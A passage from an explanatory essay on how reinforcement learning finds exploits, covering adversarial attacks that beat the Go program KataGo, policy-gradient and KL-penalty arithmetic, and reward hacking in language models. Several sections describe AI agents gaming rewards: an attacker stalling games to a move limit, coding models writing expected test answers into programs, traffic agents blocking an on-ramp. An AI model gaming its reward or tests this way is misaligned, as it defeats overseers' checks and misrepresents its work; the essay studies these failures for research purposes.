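In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) continued this contest and tried two other defences. A new attacker won 65 percent of games against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, playing at 4,096 visits. After Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training, the attacker won only 3 percent of games against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older attacker for 293 GPU-days. It learned to build larger, longer rings and won 75 percent of games against the May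 network at 4,096 visits.

Their second defence trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. With 256 visits, KataGo soon won over 95 percent of games against each attacker it trained on, but the next attacker could still beat it, even though all nine used some form of ring. A human who can defend against one of these rings can almost certainly defend against them all.

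Training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo in these rounds, which limited the number of rounds. The defence had some success against a separate attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained and had not used in the nine rounds. This attacker beat the final KataGo in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. They warn against reading too much into the 4 percent figure, because the original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for a long time before it suddenly improved.

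The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might explain the trouble with large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, only on games it played against itself. The transformer won two of three games against professionals but had the same weakness. In one 11-by-11 position that Black was winning, it estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced the estimate to 1.7 percent.

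| Defence | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play (May 2024) | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 78% | 467% |

These shares include the compute used to train any earlier attacker that the new one started from. They are also based on a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo, which lowers the original cyclic attacker's share from 14 to 10 percent. The transformer trained for only 563 GPU-days, and retraining the old attacker to beat it took 409. The transformer result is good evidence that convolution doesn't cause the weakness, but it doesn't show that the attack needs little compute.

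The results cover KataGo only up to May 2024, when the project also began releasing larger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack those networks because their modified software would have needed more work to run them.

### The gift attack

Most of the new attackers started from earlier attackers that already built rings. To find something different, Tseng and colleagues started from an early checkpoint of the original cyclic attacker, saved after 164 GPU-days, when it could beat KataGo without search but did not yet depend on rings. They trained this attacker against the December 2023 network, and it found an attack that needs no ring.

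KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones. Normally KataGo could take one back, but the attacker arranges the position so that recapturing would repeat an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. The exchange brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. Playing the stone would not benefit KataGo even without superko. The network also has an input that marks points where superko forbids a move.

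The gift attack used 6 percent of the victim's compute and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, already a superhuman setting. It failed against much deeper search, and it won no games against the original KataGo target or the transformer, even when they used only four visits. After Wu added examples to KataGo's training, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

During training, the same attacker also found a fault in its own reward. It learned to prolong games with repeated captures until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the training program scored the board as it stood. Tseng and colleagues worried that it would learn to stall in positions it would lose if the game continued. When they counted these games as losses, the share that reached the limit fell from 59 to 22 percent. It fell to zero only when they made the penalty larger than the penalty for the heaviest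 possible defeat.

### What 57 million games left out

KataGo did not find the cyclic attack in self-play, although a copy that captured the other's ring would have won, and training would have reinforced the moves that led to the capture. As far as Wang and colleagues know, human players had not found it either, despite practicing against KataGo for years.

Rings of stones are rare in normal play, and KataGo had little reason to try to capture one. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so if one side wrongly rates its ring as safe, the other also rates an attack on it as hopeless. The attack's opening moves also look bad. In a typical game that the team analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of beating the attacker passed 90 percent before the tenth move. To find the attack in self-play, a copy of KataGo would have had to play badly for most of a game to reach a capture that it rated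 as hopeless.

Tseng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Having ruled out convolution, they consider self-play a likely cause, because playing only against an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They have not ruled out a more general problem with deep learning. More self-play did not help their transformer, which became vulnerable early in training and more vulnerable as it grew stronger. The effect of Wu's 0.08 percent suggests that KataGo had lacked examples and could learn from them. But a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, since KataGo kept failing on new kinds of ring after training on many others.

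This strongly supports the sampling argument. The learner did not find a winning exploit in 57 million games because it hardly ever produced the positions that would have revealed the exploit.

The attackers are evidence that a search can find off-manifold exploits without gradients or special access to its target. The cyclic attacker started from random play and needed about a million games to find its exploit. It was rewarded for winning and could make only legal moves, and Go has no continuous forces or joint angles to adjust by tiny amounts.

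Changing the starting weights probably mattered as much as changing the opponent. When Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from the victim's weights, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million steps, by which point their other attackers had clearly improved. They do not rule out that it would have improved later. In Gleave's robot experiments, too, only attackers that started from random weights found the trick.

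A random start is not always necessary, however. Wang and colleagues started one attacker from an early KataGo checkpoint, and it found a flaw in their rule against passing. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so both should leave it alone, but the rule forced KataGo to move. This flaw was in hand-written code, not in the network, and may have been easier to find than the ring.

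Unlike an ordinary learner, the attackers could also query KataGo's network during search to see how it would reply to any move. Tseng and colleagues turned off the search of three trained attackers, which still won between 13 and 29 percent of games against victims using 512 visits. But all three had trained with search, so the test does not show whether they would have found their exploits without those queries.

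## How does a learner that only samples its own behaviour get that far?

A policy learns only from the actions it takes, but each update changes which actions it is likely to take next, so the region it samples from moves during training. A learner can end up with behaviour that its first policy would almost never have produced, as long as something along the way earns slightly more reward than what came before. The attacker that learned to capture KataGo's rings, for example, began with random moves, which would almost never produce its hundred-move trap.

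### One update

Suppose the invented hopping robot has a single motor, and its policy draws the torque a from a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ. About two-thirds of the samples fall within σ of the centre. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived the policy-gradient update for this case. After the torque a has earned the reward r, the centre changes by

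Δμ = α · (r − b) · (a − μ) / σ²

The learning rate α is a small positive number. The baseline b is usually a running average of recent rewards, so r − b is positive when the action did better than usual. a − μ is the action's distance and direction from the centre. Dividing by σ² makes the step larger for a narrow curve, where the same shift of the centre changes an action's probability more.

With μ = 0, σ = 1 and α = 0.1, a torque of 0.8 moves the centre to 0.16 if it earns two points more than usual, and to −0.16 if it earns two points less.

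The width changes too:

Δσ = α · (r − b) · ((a − μ)² − σ²) / σ³

A better-than-usual action widens the curve if it fell more than one standard deviation from the centre, and narrows the curve if it fell closer. Worse-than-usual actions have the opposite effect.

In a real policy, a network computes a different centre for each state. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give the simplest version, in which the centre μ is a weighted sum of features x(s) of the state s, and the weights change in proportion to (a − μ) · x(s) / σ². Because states with similar features share those weights, an update from one state also changes the policy's behaviour in similar states, including states it has never visited.

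### A slope and a spike

Suppose first that the reward slopes towards an exploit. Each extra unit of torque earns half a point, and the simulator starts to go badly wrong at a torque of 6. A sample that falls a distance d from the centre earns 0.5d more than the baseline, so with σ = 1 and α = 0.1 the centre moves by

0.1 × 0.5d × d = 0.05d²

This step is never negative. Samples above the centre beat the baseline and pull the centre up, while samples below it do worse than the baseline and push the centre away from them, which also moves it up. Since d² averages 1, the average step is 0.05, and a slope twice as steep would double it. On a straight slope like this one, the width stays the same on average.

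| Updates | Centre | Chance that one sample reaches 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 40 | 2 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 80 | 4 | 1 in 44 |
| 120 | 6 | 1 in 2 |

The policy did not have to sample the exploit by luck before it could start moving towards it.

Suppose instead that torques below 6 earn nothing and torques above 6 earn 10 points. As long as every sample falls below 6, r and b are both zero and the centre doesn't move. About one sample in a billion lands at least six standard deviations above the centre, so a program drawing a million torques a day would take nearly three years, on average, to draw one.

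A single hit would also have little effect. If it were one of 1,000 samples averaged into an update, the centre would move by 0.1 × 10 × 6 / 1,000 = 0.006, making another hit about 4 percent more likely.

Whether a spike is too isolated to find by sampling depends on the size of the experiment. Hide-and-seek's 90 billion time steps would include about 90 draws beyond six standard deviations if the width of the sampling distribution never changed. The chance of a draw beyond eight standard deviations is about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁵, so even an experiment of that size would almost certainly not produce one.

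*Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods in Weakly Smooth Settings* (Zhang, Erdogdu and Garg, 2021) uses a similar example, with reward only inside a window around an unknown target. It compares the bell curve, whose density falls off as exp(−d²), with curves that produce more extreme samples because their density falls off as exp(−dᵏ) for some k below 2. When the target was 3.9 units from the starting point, the curves with k below 2 found it with far fewer samples. If the window reaches one unit either side of that target, the bell curve hits it about once in 49,000 draws, and the curve with k = 1.5 hits it about once in 700.

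Rewards in real tasks are seldom straight lines or single spikes. Because the policy samples a range of actions, its update follows the slope of the reward averaged over that range. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) explains that this smoothing can give a usable uphill direction even where the raw reward is extremely jagged, though too much smoothing can erase the best solution. *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) tests a reward with two hills and a policy that starts on top of the lower one. DDPG, an established algorithm, stayed there, while the paper's own algorithm could follow the smoothed reward, which sloped clearly towards the higher hill.

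The bell curve has to be wide enough to reach the second hill, and ordinary training tends to narrow it. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) shows that with the single-peaked reward −a², the usual update always reduces σ on average. If success at the intended task halves the hopper's σ, a spike 6 units away becomes 12 standard deviations away, and the chance of a hit drops below 1 in 10³². Getting better at the task can therefore keep a policy from finding distant exploits.

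### Five unlikely actions in a row

Many exploits need several particular actions in sequence. If one needs five, and the policy takes each with probability 0.1 when the moment comes, it occurs in

0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000 episodes

If a sequence of actions occurs on average once in 100,000 episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63 percent after 100,000 episodes and 95 percent after 300,000. In hide-and-seek, 25 million episodes passed before the hiders built forts, and a sequence this rare would occur about 250 times in that many episodes. The learner has almost no chance of finding the invented stamping trick, which takes twenty unlikely actions, unless each correct action earns some reward of its own.

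Because the probabilities multiply, a rare sequence becomes common quickly once training reinforces it. When each of the five probabilities has risen from 0.1 to 0.2, the whole sequence is 32 times as common, occurring once in 3,125 episodes. At 0.5, it occurs once in 32. The average score could therefore appear unchanged for a long time and then change suddenly.

A learner can find a reward without learning to earn it again. Salimans and Chen treat the chance of reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge as another such product, of five probabilities. At one success in half a million steps, random play should collect the key at least a hundred times in 200 million frames. Yet *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recounts that DQN, a learning algorithm that mostly takes the action it currently rates best, scored zero after 200 million frames. This is probably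 because such a learner explores less widely than a random player.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tests more directly how much the starting frequency matters. It reports 325 runs in which small language models learned to write programs and could cheat on the tests. With more attempts per problem, cheating could reach half of all attempts sooner, as the waiting-time arithmetic suggests. But models that cheated more often at the start did not always reach that level sooner. In one set-up, wrong programs that happened to pass the visible tests were fairly common at first, but programs with the expected answers written into them, which were much rarer at first, eventually took over. The arithmetic can therefore estimate when an exploit will first appear, but not when it will dominate.

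### What else widens the search

A random starting policy samples many different actions, which helps explain why Gleave's robots and the Go attackers found tricks that already competent players missed. But *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that a policy's own random exploration may not be enough to reach the best policy. The paper's proofs avoid this problem by assuming a simulator that can restart episodes in all the important states.

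Long episodes let small deviations add up. Suppose each action shifts a total, such as a robot's sideways drift, by an independent random amount with standard deviation 1, and training changes the average shift from 0 to 0.1. The change is hard to see in any single action. After 3,600 actions, or three minutes for a robot that acts twenty times a second, the average drift is 360 and the standard deviation is √3,600, or 60. The new policy therefore typically ends about six standard deviations from the old policy's average.

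Laidlaw and colleagues show this effect in a simulated diabetes patient. The agent sets the insulin dose, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy leaves glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They then compared two penalties, one for taking different actions from the base policy and one for reaching different states. The base policy's true reward was −72,600. The best result with the penalty on actions was no better, at −73,400, but the penalty on states raised it to −47,600.

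An opponent that keeps learning also pushes a learner to try new behaviour, because each new strategy puts the other side in situations it had no reason to enter before. In hide-and-seek, the seekers started surfing on boxes only after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away. This doesn't help when both sides share the same mistake, as copies of KataGo did in self-play.

Engineers can also reward an agent for reaching states it has seldom seen. With such an exploration bonus, the agent in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* soon learned the way to the first key. *Go-Explore* (2019), a method built for games with rare rewards, found a little-known bug in Montezuma's Revenge called the "treasure room curse". An exploration bonus gives the agent a learning signal where the task reward doesn't change, and leads it towards unfamiliar states, which programmers are least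 likely to have tested.

### Larger networks, longer training and finer actions

If training finds exploits by moving gradually, a more capable agent should get further. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this by training agents on misspecified rewards while varying network size, training length, action precision and observation noise. The more capable agents often earned more of the reward they were trained on and less of the true reward. In some cases, agents above a capability threshold behaved in a qualitatively different way, and their true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues warn that such jumps make systems hard to monitor, because tests on a weaker agent may not reveal the problem.

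The update rule suggests some plausible reasons, though the results don't establish them. Longer training allows more updates towards higher reward and more chances to sample a rare sequence of actions. Finer actions can hit a narrow target that coarse ones skip over, and a larger network can represent behaviour that depends on more exact conditions.

Three of the tasks have since become standard tests, and Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on them again. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

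| Task | Base policy | Trained on the misspecified reward | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

In the traffic task, the agents' cars block a motorway on-ramp, and the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Traffic already on the motorway then moves fast, which raises the average speed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same behaviour. The table confirms that training on these rewards goes badly wrong, but it compares training methods, not agents of different capability.

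Evidence on model size is mixed, and the later results come from language models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models exploited flawed rewards less, though exploits still made up 11.9 percent of outputs in the best case, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on an improved reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters against a weak automatic grader. A panel of stronger graders rated the larger models' work higher, but the share of newly credited points that the panel rejected grew at about the same rate for all sizes. These results may be compatible with those of Pan and colleagues if a larger model is better at both the exploit and the real task, and which one it favours depends on which earns more reward and is easier to reach.

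All these experiments involve flawed rewards. Blocking an on-ramp, for example, earns its score in a traffic simulator that works correctly. The results are therefore evidence about how far training can move a policy, but only indirect evidence about whether the policy will reach a simulator's errors.

### Which exploits should training find?

On this account, training should find exploits that have a slope leading to them or that need only a short sequence of fairly likely actions, and it should miss isolated ones. This prediction is easy to fit to a case afterwards, because one can usually imagine a slope leading to whatever the agent found. The best tests are therefore cases where there is evidence of the slope besides the agent's success.

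Sims's twitching swimmers pass this test, because the equations of the Euler method show that a slightly faster twitch gains slightly more energy. The racing car's impossible steering is similar, since each correction slightly quicker than a real motor allows could earn slightly more reward. The game records show that KataGo's attacker also progressed step by step, from simpler traps to rings, while there was no such route in KataGo's own self-play.

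The passing trick in Go and the overflow in Feldt's aircraft-landing simulator took hardly any search to find, because random candidates were already close to them. The first key in Montezuma's Revenge fits the other half of the prediction. It is a well-measured isolated reward, though not an exploit, and agents reached it reliably only with a demonstration or an exploration bonus.

Box surfing is harder to explain. It takes about five actions in a row, but it appeared some 270 million episodes after the hiders began locking ramps. If each action had a one in ten chance, the full sequence would have occurred about once every 100,000 episodes, or thousands of times by then. Either the actions were much less likely than that, or early successes were too rare in each batch to change the policy much.

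The Q*bert jackpot is the hardest case to explain. Its trigger is unknown and only one of three training runs found it, so it may be an isolated reward that the run reached by luck. The evolution strategy used there may also have increased the effect of such luck, because a single lucky game can put a network among the few used to produce the next round.

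## Why might language models be different?

In reinforcement learning, a language model is the policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. A complete response to a prompt is usually one episode. It receives a single reward at the end, from either a reward model or a program that checks the answer.

Several features of language model training could make off-manifold exploits rarer than in robots and games. The policy starts from a pretrained model that already writes sensible text, and training often penalizes it for moving away from that model. It outputs discrete tokens rather than continuous motor torques. Training runs collect fewer episodes, and many tasks end after one response and involve no physics. The pretraining data also includes descriptions of cheating, so the model may find ordinary cheats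 before strange ones. These features usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate.

### What the KL penalty charges

Training with a KL penalty maximises

J_β(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π_ref is the reference policy (normally the starting model), and β is the penalty weight. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

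KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

averaged over responses that the new policy π writes. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

If an exploit has probability p under the reference policy and training makes it nearly certain, the ratio inside the logarithm is about 1/p, so the divergence is about log(1/p). The table gives this divergence when every token of the exploit has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy.

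| Unlikely tokens | Average tries by blind sampling | Divergence | Cost at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 9.2 nats | 0.46 reward units |
| 2 | 10⁸ | 18 nats | 0.92 |
| 5 | 10²⁰ | 46 nats | 2.3 |
| 20 | 10⁸⁰ | 184 nats | 9.2 |

Each extra token adds 0.46 units to the penalty but multiplies the waiting time by 10,000. If many responses contain the same trick, p is their combined probability.

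The policy with the highest penalised score has a simple form:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If the 20-token trick gets 9 units more reward than ordinary responses, this policy uses it about 1.5 percent of the time. If it gets 10 units more, the policy uses it almost always, with odds of about 7 million to one. A reward model that overrates a response enough can therefore make even an extremely unlikely exploit worth its penalty.

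### Worth the cost but never sampled

Training with a KL penalty reinforces an exploit only if the exploit increases reward by more than the KL penalty subtracts, and only if training samples the exploit or something leading towards it. The penalty directly affects only the first condition.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a bound that contains both. They define the coverage coefficient C as the largest ratio between a response's probability under π\* and its probability under π_ref. Roughly, C is the number of responses one must draw from the reference policy before a high reward turns up by chance. In the worst case, a standard method that explores only by sampling its current policy needs at least on the order of

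min{ C, exp(R_max / β) }

rewards, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With R_max = 10 and β = 0.05, the 20-token exploit pays, C is about 10⁸⁰, and the learner will not find it by chance. With R_max = 1, the exploit does not pay. No response can then become more than e²⁰, or about 500 million, times as likely under π\* as under π_ref.

Methods that deliberately seek informative responses can need far fewer rewards. But in the simplified class of models that Foster and colleagues study, any algorithm must still draw about that many samples from the model. They also prove that, under further assumptions, exploring token by token makes the coverage of single tokens matter instead of the coverage of whole responses. For the invented exploit, this would reduce the relevant ratio from 10⁸⁰ to 10⁴. As with the hopping robot, whether the learner finds the exploit depends on whether part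 of the trick already gives it a signal to follow.

### When the penalty fails in theory

Engineers use a KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail to do this. In its model, the measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The outcome depends on how often the reference policy produces responses with enormous errors, and so on whether X is heavy-tailed under that policy, meaning that the probability of X exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t.

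Suppose a base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. A policy that gets a reward of 1,000 on 1 percent of its responses raises the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.15 nats. A policy that gets a reward of a million on one response in 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With a light tail such as e⁻ᵗ, either policy would diverge by about 10 nats.

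When the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and being no more useful. But if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as engineers relax the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the two don't seem to be independent in practice. They suggest this is why earlier work found that quality fell under heavy optimisation even though reward models appear light-tailed.

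The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the example, a policy could adopt a response worth more than 1,000 units with only a small penalty for diverging from the reference policy, but training would rarely sample that response because its probability under the reference policy is one in a billion.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores for random strings, which were ambiguous.

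Random sampling reveals little about extremes, so they also searched directly for strings that Starling rated highly. The best string had a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁸² under Llama. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would gain about 0.026 units of reward but add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, which is worthwhile only if β is below about 0.002. Both barriers would stop ordinary training from adopting this string. However, a stronger search might find better strings, and two fairly small reward models are a narrow sample.

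### The same remedy outside language

If the penalty is what protects language models, it should also protect policies that have nothing to do with language. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on the simulated diabetes patient, the traffic and pandemic tasks, a language model, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. Under the grid world's flawed reward function, the robot also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. For the language model, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward.

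| Median true reward | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Best penalty on states reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions |

The KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse in every task. This is the best available evidence about the effect of a single feature, because the tasks and rewards stayed the same while the penalty changed. It suggests that robots and game players look more prone to exploits partly because engineers usually train them without such a penalty.

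The table may overstate how well the penalties work, because it shows the weight that gave the highest true reward, and an engineer could not normally measure true reward. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the KL penalty did little more than return the policy to its starting level. These tasks also involve misspecified rewards, not simulator errors.

In single-response training, the whole response counts as one action, so a penalty on actions also penalizes the states reached. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ once language models act over many turns, where small changes can add up as they did in the glucose task.

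They also argue for measuring distance with the χ² divergence instead of KL, because it grows much faster as a response becomes less likely. Making a response of probability p certain gives a χ² divergence of 1/p − 1, and their method penalizes the square root of this. For the 20-token exploit, the penalty is about 10⁴⁰, compared with 184 under KL. In their language-model experiment, training with the χ² penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, only slightly above the 16.81 reached with KL.

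Many recent training runs use no KL penalty at all. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set its weight to zero by default because they saw no improvement from it. If runs like these turn out to have few off-manifold exploits, the penalty can't be the reason.

A penalty can also preserve cheating. The formula for π\* implies that two responses with the same reward keep the relative frequency they had under the reference policy. If a checking program accepts both honest and dishonest answers, a strong penalty therefore keeps them in their original proportions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a small controlled experiment in which training without a penalty would have reduced cheating. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

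### Does training go beyond the starting model?

A language model with random weights would produce gibberish and almost never earn a reward, so reinforcement learning has to start from a pretrained model. But this may also limit what the search explores, since most responses that depart from what the model has learned earn no reward either. In Go, by contrast, the attackers that found the ring trick started with random play or close to it.

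Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, began a dispute about how confining a pretrained start is. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training taught the model to solve new problems, the trained model should solve more problems than the original even when both get many attempts.

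Yue and colleagues found the reverse. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 mathematics problems. Its single-attempt success rate on those problems rose from 9.9 to 42.5 percent, but the share it solved within 256 attempts fell from 67.2 to 64.3 percent. On a 30-problem contest, another trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that its starting model solved. The researchers also read the reasoning for 25 of the hardest solved problems in one set and found that the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24, so lucky guesses don't explain its success.

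*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every possible response some probability, however small. Strictly speaking, no response lies outside the starting model's range, so the dispute makes sense only for a stated number of attempts. The paper compares models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks.

*The Invisible Leash?* mainly tested ProRL, a method of prolonged training. The ProRL paper, which shares four authors with *The Invisible Leash?*, had argued that the method solves problems the starting model cannot solve even with extensive sampling. That claim held for 48 questions, which a later ProRL model solved and its starting model missed, but the ProRL model also missed 175 that the starting model solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 12 to 96 percent,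 but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

ProRL also resets its reference policy from time to time, which weakens the KL penalty as a limit on distance. If the invented exploit's probability had risen from 10⁻⁸⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰ by the time of a reset, a policy certain to use it would have a KL of 92 nats from the new reference, instead of 184 from the old one. Over enough resets, a policy could move far from the original reference without the penalty ever becoming large enough to stop it.

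Later results mostly support a middle position. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after short training. The starting model also solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. Longer training added modest gains in reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used the trained model's token at about 4 percent of positions and sampled from the starting model elsewhere, which recovered 90.5 percent of the benefit of training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training can widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve, depending on the training data, the benchmark and the starting model.

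There is good evidence that short training on single-response problems mainly makes existing solutions more likely, but it does not establish a general limit. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) notes that, because of ProRL's results, the conclusion applies only to the methods and training lengths that researchers have tested. The largest model Yue and colleagues trained or tested had 32 billion parameters, and the main comparisons by Wu and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion.

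Wu and colleagues trained two copies of the same pretrained model on the same problems, one to imitate written solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of solvable problems on four of six benchmarks, while imitation reduced it on none. The pretrained start therefore did not impose the limit by itself, which fits the argument that the limit comes from learning only from the model's own samples.

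These experiments all count correct answers, but an exploit may be easier to find than a correct answer, because a trick that fools a reward model may work on every prompt, while a correct answer normally fits only one problem. In the run by Yue and colleagues, each of 450 training steps drew 8 responses to each of 128 problems, which makes 460,800 responses in total but only about 230 per problem. If a trick occurred once in 100,000 responses, it would appear four or five times during training, although it would never appear on most of the problems.

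*Wrong the Same Way* gives some support for this reasoning. In a small controlled setting, it compares one policy shared by all prompts with a separate policy for each prompt. As one parameter varied, the share of cheating under the shared policy rose from 5.1 to 100 percent, while the separate policies always cheated less than the starting model. Sharing could also suppress cheating, so it can't be a complete explanation. Still, tests that sample one prompt a few hundred times may greatly underestimate what training can find.

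### Discrete tokens and fewer samples

Language models choose from discrete tokens, whereas a robot's controller can adjust torque by very small amounts. This difference alone cannot explain much, because Go and Atari also have discrete actions and searches found exploits in both. Even when actions are discrete, their probabilities change smoothly, so training can still move gradually toward an exploit if partial versions of it earn slightly more reward.

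Yue and colleagues instead suggest that the size of the action space may explain why language models differ, but they do not test its effect separately from that of starting from a pretrained model. A Go player chooses among at most 362 moves, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step. However, pretraining makes most of those tokens very unlikely in any given place, so the raw count exaggerates the difference.

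Language models also train on fewer episodes. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) notes that runs often stop after a few hundred steps. The run by Yue and colleagues had 460,800 responses, about a thousandth of the number of episodes in the hide-and-seek experiment. But a thousand times as many samples would only reveal behaviour that is a thousand times rarer, and a behaviour becomes 10,000 times rarer if it requires one more token with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

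The direct tests of sample size are inconclusive. When Yue and colleagues drew 32 responses per problem instead of 8, the trained model solved slightly more problems within 128 attempts. However, they could run only 220 steps of this training, so the comparison changed both the sample size and the length of training. Longer training reduced coverage, the share of problems solved within a given number of attempts, at each checkpoint from step 150 to step 450.

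### One response or many turns

In a single-response task, the environment only adds each token to the text. Unlike a physics simulator, which might let a foot sink into the floor, it does this without error, so only the reward can be wrong. Agents that search, run programs or edit files have a richer environment, and each result can put them in a new state.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether training extends a model's abilities further when the model can take extra turns. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions to answer using a search tool, and rewarded only exact answers. Some test questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt, the trained model solved 81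 of 100 such questions and the starting model solved 77.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on tasks of this kind, but their numbers are too small to establish this. The trained model gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. The model also gained five and lost one on questions with two independent searches, which casts doubt on sequential searching as the explanation.

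*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also finds that training can extend what the starting model can do. It attributes most of the gains to carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, and warns that the advantage can shrink or reverse when an agent has few turns. Neither work measures exploits, but both suggest that results from mathematics problems answered in a single response are a poor guide to what agents will find over many turns.

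### Knowing how to cheat

Pretraining text includes many accounts of people gaming tests, so a language model may already have a substantial probability of producing some cheats before reinforcement learning starts. Suppose a coding model writes the expected test answers into its program once in 100 attempts. Neither the KL penalty nor the difficulty of finding the cheat would then offer much protection. Making the cheat certain would add 4.6 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.23 reward units at β = 0.05, and a batch of 1,024 responses would contain about ten examples.

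An easy cheat may also keep training from finding a strange one. GRPO, the policy-gradient method in most of these experiments, scores each response by comparing it with other responses to the same prompt:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Once every response passes the tests by cheating, all the rewards are equal, so training no longer pushes the policy toward finding a flaw in the testing software. This would make language models' exploits look more like human cheating than like the twitching of Sims's creatures. The argument applies less to a reward model whose scores have no fixed maximum, because a stranger response could always score higher.

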